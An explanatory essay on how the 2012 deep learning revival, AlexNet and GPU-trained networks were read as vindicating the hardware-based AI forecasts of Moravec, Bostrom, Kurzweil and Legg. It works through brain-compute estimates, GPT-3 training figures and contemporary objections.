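# How the deep learning revival was read as vindicating compute-centric forecasts of AI

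## What was the deep learning revival, and how was it explained?

The deep learning revival was the return of neural networks to the centre of artificial intelligence (AI) research around 2012. Researchers had worked on these learning programs, which loosely resemble the brain, since the 1950s and had twice lost interest in them. Then, within a few years, networks with many layers set records in speech and image recognition, and much of the field switched to them. Leading figures in the revival said the old method now worked because computers had become fast enough and collections of labelled examples large enough.

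From the 1970s, a few writers predicted human-level AI by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. Their forecasts were compute-centric, meaning that they dated AI capabilities mainly by when enough compute would become available. (Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs, or can perform, for a task.) If neural networks had needed only faster computers, as this explanation suggested, these writers seemed to have tracked the right variable. Whether they had depends on what happened in 2012 and on exactly what the explanation claims.

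### Neural networks and the chips that train them

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A "deep" network has many layers. The review article *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares the weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters, to knobs that determine its output for any input.

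Training sets the network's weights. For image recognition, researchers collect pictures and label each one, but they don't write rules for what a dog looks like. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training program takes a small batch of pictures, measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and takes the next batch.

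The difficult step is working out the effect of each weight, because a weight in an early layer affects the answer only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how that error depends on the last layer. It then uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input. One backward sweep gives the effect of every weight. Several groups discovered the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular, according to Understanding AI's history of the period, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

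By the late 1990s, a system that Yann LeCun and others had built around a neural network trained with backpropagation was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. But the networks of the time could not handle larger and more complex images, and most researchers moved to other techniques. LeCun and colleagues recall a common belief that training would get stuck at a poor setting of the weights that no small change could improve. This rarely turned out to be a problem in large networks. Interest began to recover around 2006, when a small group of researchers found that training deep networks on unlabelled data first gave them sensible starting weights.

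This takes a great deal of arithmetic, because the program repeats the calculation many times for every weight and every example. Much of the arithmetic can run in parallel, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU). A personal computer's central processor calculates largely in sequence, while a GPU has hundreds of small processing units that work at the same time. Chip makers developed this arrangement for drawing video-game scenes. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other purposes. LeCun and colleagues, who worked in the field at the time, put the speed-up from GPUs at 10 or 20 times for the speech networks of 2009. Understanding AI puts it at hundreds of times for the image network of 2012.

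### The ImageNet result of 2012

The data came from a separate project. In 2007, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building a collection of labelled photographs far larger than her previous one, which held about 9,000. She and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to label it. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, cut that to two years. Li's team published the collection, ImageNet, in 2009, and it eventually held about 15 million images in some 22,000 categories.

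From 2010 an annual contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, an older learning technique, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition. Later writers named the network AlexNet, after lead author Alex Krizhevsky. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. Training it for 90 passes through the 1.2 million images took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX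 580s, which were consumer GPUs. The network was too large for one card's memory, so the team split it across both.

The well-known 15.3% error rate slightly overstates how well a single network performed. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 18.2%. That was still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's, so one network trained on two graphics cards accounted for about three quarters of the winning margin.

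AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had developed some twenty years earlier. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can detect an edge or a patch of fur wherever one appears. One that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet also had some newer parts, whose separate effects the team measured. These included rectified linear units (ReLUs), a simpler non-linear function that speeds up training, and dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples.

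GPU-trained networks had won contests before ImageNet. Markoff (2012), in the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported that in 2011 a program from a Swiss laboratory at the University of Lugano identified 99.46% of the images in a German traffic-sign contest. The human participants averaged 98.84%. The laboratory's Jürgen Schmidhuber later complained, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, that histories which start with ImageNet leave this out. He is right about the dates, but computer vision researchers changed their methods in large numbers only after the ImageNet result, most of them within a year or two.

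### The GPU-and-data account

The participants' explanation, here called the GPU-and-data account, is that neural networks succeeded after 2012 because computers became fast enough and labelled datasets large enough. It began as a prediction in 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on their network's size were the memory of current GPUs and the training time they were willing to tolerate. Their experiments suggested that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", because performance had so far risen whenever they made the network larger or trained it longer. That November, Hinton told Markoff that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster".

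*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* was republished in 2017 with a new prologue that applies the same idea to the disappointments of the 1980s, when many researchers decided that learning a deep network from random starting weights was just too difficult. The authors call that conclusion incorrect and write that, to perform well, deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". LeCun similarly said in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the methods work very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, and that researchers had only recently gained access to them.

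The 2012 prediction came true, but not through waiting alone. By 2015 the error of the best networks had fallen by a further factor of three, which the epilogue of the 2017 republication attributes to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

The participants have also given different causes at different times. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues attributed the ImageNet win to the efficient use of GPUs and to three methods (ReLUs, dropout and a technique for making extra training images by deforming existing ones). The 2017 epilogue calls Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, credits the victory mainly to Li's labelled images and Krizhevsky's use of multiple GPUs, and plays down the novelty of the network. Yet it attributes the wider rise of deep learning to a series of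 advances in architecture and training procedures. Hinton is an author of all three texts. These accounts come from people who know the work firsthand and have a stake in how it is remembered, and they do not settle how much each cause mattered.

### Three claims about compute

The GPU-and-data account can imply at least three different claims about compute, which readers often conflate: that it was necessary for the revival, that it was the last missing ingredient, and that it explains most of the progress. Any of these could be true while another is false, and later sections test each.

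The most modest claim is that compute was necessary. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because no chip then had the processing power of a 2012 GPU. The article adds that he would not have had enough images either, which makes data necessary in the same sense. A necessary condition gives a forecaster only an earliest date, since the capability cannot arrive before the hardware but may arrive long after it.

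Calling compute the last missing ingredient is a stronger claim than calling it necessary, because it implies that the ideas and data were ready and the field lacked only the hardware. Forecasters need something close to this claim if they want to use hardware trends to predict when a capability will arrive. The order of events does not obviously support it. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, and researchers were training speech networks on GPUs by 2009, the year ImageNet appeared. If ImageNet had taken until 2015, compute would have been just as necessary to AlexNet, but data would have been the last ingredient to arrive. The claim does have some support, since GPUs were faster in 2012 than in 2006, and the contest data had been available for two years before a deep network won.

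The claim that compute explains most of the progress is about how much compute contributed, both to the 2012 breakthrough and in the years since. Compute might have been the last thing missing in 2012 but have contributed little afterwards, or the reverse. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that growth in compute improved language models, the networks that predict text, more than better algorithms did between 2012 and 2023. Such an estimate requires a common unit for the contributions of compute and better algorithms.

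### Units for comparing hardware and ideas

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at a trillion FLOP/s for one day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of a GPU's price. Price-performance can rise even while chips become more expensive. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Training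 compute can grow faster than price-performance because developers can also spend more money or train for longer.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues count one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Most estimates also include gains from better data, not only better algorithms. Progress can also be measured as the rise in performance at a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both ways.

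The factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed is its compute-equivalent gain. If an older method needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a newer one needs 25, the gain is 4. Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁰ FLOP by the older method, and some years later trains another with 10²¹ FLOP by the newer method, whose gain is 4. The second model has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed to match it. Effective compute has grown 40-fold, ten-fold from extra compute and four-fold from the better method. Because the two factors multiply, analysts usually compare their logarithms, which attributes about 62% of the growth to extra compute and 38% to the method.

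The calculation treats the gain of 4 as a fixed property of the newer method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead define the gain as a function of compute, because they found that some improvements raise efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. Where that holds, part of the method's benefit is available only to those who already have the compute, and the split between 62% and 38% depends on the size of the training run.

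## What did hardware-based forecasts say before 2012?

Forecasters who used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive first estimated how much computing the human brain does. They then extrapolated computer prices to find when a machine that fast would be affordable, and made an assumption about when the software would follow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the argument over more than twenty years. Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg later made versions of it. The first two steps only give a date for the hardware, so the predictions also depended on the assumption about software, where the four differed most.

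### Moravec's case for raw power

In the 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, where he wrote programs that steered a robot by camera. The laboratory's founder, John McCarthy, thought existing computers could be intelligent with the right programs. Moravec's work on vision convinced him that those computers were far too slow.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of the human brain. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He assumed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each whole image, or about 10,000 operations a second on million-point images. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this estimate tenfold because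 a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image, but a second method, based on the number of neurons, again gave a factor of about a million.

Moravec compared AI with early aviation. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and he argued that engineers refine their wings best after some experience with bad aeroplanes. He thought faster computers would likewise help researchers produce the missing software, by letting them try crude methods, compare the results and find better ones. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a version of the argument for a science fiction magazine, Moravec (1978) gave an example from his own research. His robot's program took several minutes to process each camera frame, so he often needed hours to judge a single change. He could not reasonably try ideas that would slow it down by another factor of 10 or 100.

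In the 1978 version, Moravec also predicted that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost $1 million by about 1988. He estimated that a million small computers would match a brain, at $1,000 each or $1 billion in total. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up to a thousandfold fall in ten years.

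### The 1998 estimate

Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The 1998 paper measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In an estimate this rough, an instruction is comparable to a FLOP. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job.

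The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as densely, matching the whole brain takes:

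1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Much of the uncertainty lies in this second calculation. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, a tenth as much. He switched to volume because, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that its special-purpose chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak support for his estimate.

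The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would dedicate such a machine to imitating one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. Personal computers provided just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to become about a million times faster, which would take 20 doublings. That would happen around 2017 if speed doubled every year, as Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or around 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s. He predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

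Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a finished mind, not to train one. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every machine. He also assumed very efficient programs, since the figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. The programs would have to reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, and nobody yet knew how to write them for most of the brain.

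### The long stall

Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made little progress towards human abilities. This looks like strong evidence against hardware-based forecasts. Moravec answered that AI researchers had not been using the faster computers.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that shrinking budgets kept the computing power of AI programs flat until 1990. Military funding gave AI researchers access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but they had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The money spent on each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled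 yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, computers began to recognise print and speech, and robots drove across the country.

Computer chess avoided the stall because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until Deep Blue's victory. Moravec credited the improvement to a few good ideas, large stores of opening and endgame positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

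In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that chess was a fair comparison. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because computer speed seemed to limit progress there. They chose problems where they thought programs were held back by a lack of knowledge. If they were right, progress in chess is weak evidence about the rest of AI. Hanson also asked whether funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the few who remained.

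Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that compute was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time. He sketched a model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, AI arrives in year 20. If funders keep only 125 researchers and spend the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

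Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both computers and researchers. This gap is serious because Moravec accepted that people had to make discoveries but had no estimate of how many they needed or how much help faster computers would be. The stall fits both his view that AI lacked compute and the view that it lacked ideas, because for thirty years most of the field had neither fast machines nor successful methods.

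### What Moravec predicted, and for when

Later readers disagree about what Moravec's dates refer to. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a critique of forecasts based on biological comparisons, presented *Mind Children* as predicting human-level AI around 2010. Moravec's defenders reply that he gave dates only for the hardware. His texts give dates for both, so neither reading fits all of them.

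| Text | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date for hardware | Date for humanlike machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 essay | 10¹² | About 1988, for $1 million | About 1988, if software keeps pace |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 |
| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for about $1,000 | By about 2048 for the hardest human skills |
| Preface to *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, for $1,000 | About 2038 |

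*Mind Children* gives 2010 as a date for hardware, the year when a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations a second if the trend continued. The book also has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", and describes robots of about 2038 that perceive and move about as well as people and reason far better.

Moravec treated these as dates for humanlike intelligence as well as for hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. His next book, *Robot*, again put humanlike competence forty years away, after four decade-long generations of robots with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. In the 1998 paper, Moravec pictured computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, and expected it to cover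 the highest peaks, such as social interaction, "within another half century".

He often failed to distinguish the two kinds of date. In 2004 he introduced a list of his predictions for "human level robotic intelligence", but nearly every entry gives the year when a computer at a given price would be fast enough. In one reply to the commentators on his 1998 paper, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", well before the date in his book. On the fairest reading, in 1988 he expected humanlike machines around 2028, and by 1998 he expected them around 2040, roughly a decade after he thought the hardware would be cheap.

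### Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting AI much smarter than the best human brains by about 2033. He used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access.

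Bostrom treated software as a separate problem, which he expected neuroscience to solve. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years, by 2012, scientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to program them. The hardware arrived when he had expected, and in a 2005 postscript he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and that his paper had presented only the case in favour.

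Bostrom did not foresee the method that succeeded in 2012. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". AlexNet, which was trained with backpropagation, had 650,000 neurons. Moravec correctly predicted that learning would displace hand-written programs as computers grew faster, but in his replies to the 1998 commentary he wrote that more specialised designs seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots. Both men could be right that compute mattered and still be wrong about which programs would use it.

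Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author, expected software to come from studying the brain, as Bostrom did, but gave firmer dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match that around 2020. He argued that the growth of computing was itself accelerating, and predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

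Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relied on hardware trends but did not derive a date from an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and noted that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards already reached about 10¹³. He concluded that compute was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". More compute would still help researchers search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

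Legg guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, and related methods could fill the role of the brain's cortex. His most likely year for roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2025, the mean of his estimate was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He kept this forecast at the end of 2011. His forecast is compute-centric only in a loose sense, because the date depends on how fast researchers find algorithms once hardware is plentiful.

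Legg has since given a similar estimate for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of it by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, covering the whole range of human cognition, three to six years later. His forecast at the end of 2011 implies roughly even odds of human-level AGI by 2027, so his view has changed little if by "roughly human level" he meant about what he now means by "minimal". The new estimate cannot confirm the old one, because he made both and the deadline has not passed.

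### Objections at the time

McCarthy (1976) objected to Moravec's argument within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it with good enough programs, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

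McCarthy also called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false", and proposed a test of it. If such solutions were known, a slow computer could run them, given enough time. On Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate a solution to vision, if he had one.

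The test works well against the idea that researchers already had the programs and were waiting for speed, but less well against Moravec's other argument, that researchers need fast computers to find the programs. Someone who waits nine hours for each picture can run a finished program but can hardly develop one by trial and error. Moravec made this complaint about his robot experiments.

The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch raised the software objection again in the 1998 peer commentary. Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and in Duch's view little came of it. He argued that speed was necessary, but that researchers also had to work out the structure of an intelligent machine, including how it should represent knowledge. Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underestimated scale. A human brain is only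 about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, whereas he estimated that AI researchers had been using computers a hundred-millionth as powerful as the human brain. He added that evolution had reached human intelligence by small, useful steps, and he expected engineers to be able to do the same. This is a reason to think the problem can be solved, but it gives no basis for predicting how long the steps will take.

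Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the brain estimate because the retina, a thin, highly optimised sheet, may not represent the rest of the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower Moravec's 100 million MIPS to between 1 million and 10 million. (Sandberg wrote that the original figure might be too small, but by his numbers it would be too large.) He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from signals between groups of neurons in the cortex.

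The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is only about 13 doublings. In a hardware forecast, that difference moves the date by about 13 years if computing power doubles every year, or 27 if it doubles every two years. A mistake about software could move the date by any amount, because there is no trend from which to estimate how quickly the missing ideas will come.

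Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, questioned Legg about this kind of uncertainty in the comments on his 2009 forecast. Shulman argued that people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience disagreed widely about dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before assigning 90% probability to an 18-year span. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave estimates similar to his, though he acknowledged that they were probably a biased sample.

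Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* examines the argument that cheap processors will match the brain and that the software will follow within a couple of decades. It also considers what would happen if sceptics were right that the software will take much longer. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so when someone finally wrote the program, its owners could immediately run many copies or run it very fast. Slow progress on software would therefore delay human-level AI but make its effects more sudden.

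## Why was the revival taken as support for those forecasts?

The hardware-based forecasts could not reliably predict when the software would arrive. After 2012, some readers decided this mattered less than the critics had thought, because neural networks, an old kind of software, had begun to work once computers were much faster. The fullest statements of this view came after May 2020, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text.

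### Who drew the inference

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as support for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple learning algorithms become generally intelligent when given enough compute and data. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, but its design was simple and already two years old. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after reading a few examples.

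Gwern had once dismissed compute-centric forecasting as close to numerology. In 2020 he wrote that he had been wrong: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". He credited Moravec in particular. As he read them, Moravec's curves put affordable insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first sub-human ones in the 2020s. He wrote that these forecasts were "holding up" and called this a vindication.

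Carl Shulman defended Moravec more cautiously in a reply to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue that ridicules an imaginary Moravec. He attributed progress to compute, researchers' work and time, but thought compute should have "pride of place" in a forecast because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few. He judged that Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem", although AI was years behind Moravec's dates.

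In *Reflections on 2025*, a humorous year-end letter, Samuel Albanie (2025) called the idea the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie used to design specialised vision networks at Oxford, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute beat the designs he had spent months on. He then found Moravec's papers, including the 1998 claim that AI improves "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". Much larger computers were due within a few years, so he concluded that, if Moravec was right, "we are not approaching a plateau".

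Gwern and Albanie both changed their minds when results surprised them. This is good evidence that scale achieved more than informed people expected, but weaker evidence about why it did.

### AlexNet, GPT-3 and the brain estimate

Two calculations make Moravec's numbers look close to what happened. He put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, each of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Together they had:

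2 × 1.58 × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 3% of 10¹⁴

Gwern estimates that the whole machine cost about $1,500, close to the $1,000 at which Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense. Even the 3% seems about right for a program that only recognises images. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons.

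The comparison is rough. MIPS counts instructions, some of which only move or compare numbers, while a GPU's peak FLOP/s assumes that all its arithmetic units are constantly busy. OpenAI assumed that the cards averaged a third of their peak, which reduces the 3% to 1%. A larger problem is that Moravec's figure is for running a mind, whereas AlexNet's cards were training a network. By OpenAI's count, the trained network needs about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image. At ten images a second, the rate Moravec assumed for the eye, that comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 0.015% of his brain figure, about 200 times less than the 3% based on the training cards' peak speed.

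For GPT-3 the comparison is between totals. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argued that training a model resembles the learning a person does in a lifetime, and suggested multiplying the brain's speed by about a billion seconds, or 32 years. With Moravec's figure, this gives:

10¹⁴ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training used 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward sweep of training roughly triples the work. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

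6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. GPT-3's training thus took about three times as many operations as a brain would perform in 32 years at Moravec's estimated speed.

Commentators made this comparison after GPT-3 existed; Moravec did not predict the match. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. The method he trusted most gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Over a billion seconds, that becomes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so a training run could be about 300 times larger than GPT-3's or 30 times smaller and still match a lifetime of brain computation. Estimates that scale up newer neural-network models of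 the retina would put GPT-3 at least 30 times short.

GPT-3 also did not have the abilities of a 32-year-old. Gwern guessed that its error in predicting text was about twice a person's. He extrapolated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. If that figure is even roughly right, the closeness of the two totals is weak evidence of when a model will reach human level.

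### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the argument formally. Reconstructed from what they wrote, it has five steps:

1. Before the revival, Moravec and others said that AI's abilities would rise with the hardware available to researchers.
2. Neural networks, which had disappointed researchers for decades, succeeded once hardware had grown.
3. So hardware had been the main constraint on AI.
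4. Hardware will remain the main constraint until AI reaches human level.
5. So forecasts that date human-level AI by hardware deserve trust.

Moravec said in advance that ability follows hardware, and his 1998 paper listed what robot vision could do at different speeds. Tracking a white line took about 1 MIPS, following a road about 100, and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter about 10,000. But this list cannot establish that hardware caused the improvement, because research effort accumulated over the same years. Shulman acknowledged that if compute and labour had grown in perfect step, it would be impossible to tell from the historical record which contributed more. He looked instead to other evidence, such as experiments that run old and new programs on old and new computers.

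To show that old methods succeeded on new hardware, one needs cases in which the method stayed the same. Gwern quotes a story from Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Around 1981, after hearing Hinton speak, Norvig and some fellow graduate students built a neural network. It learned a toy problem, but on the first real one it ran for about two days without converging, and they went back to programs based on hand-written knowledge. Gwern calculates that a 2020 GPU could do the same arithmetic in under a thousandth of a second. Norvig thinks computing power was probably the biggest difference between then and 2012, but he also mentions ImageNet, a new non-linear function, dropout and better training. The story shows how severe the shortage of compute was, but not that the same program would have succeeded on a faster machine.

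The revival shows that hardware was *the* constraint only if everything else was already in place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper who later co-founded OpenAI, did not think it was. In a passage Gwern quotes, he says the ideas existed but the field lacked labelled data, compute and "conviction" that combining them would work. Gwern also stresses conviction, arguing that nobody used the supercomputers of the 1990s to develop neural networks, and that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computers and science budgets. If so, part of what was missing was the willingness to spend, which does not follow hardware trends.

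A rough calculation supports Gwern for AlexNet but not for GPT-3. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by OpenAI's estimate. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, could have done that in about four days if memory and idle time are ignored. So sufficient hardware for AlexNet existed in 1997, but vision researchers had no realistic access to it. GPT-3's training would have taken the same supercomputer more than 6,000 years. Hardware was therefore a limit for GPT-3, and hardware forecasters can fairly claim that as support.

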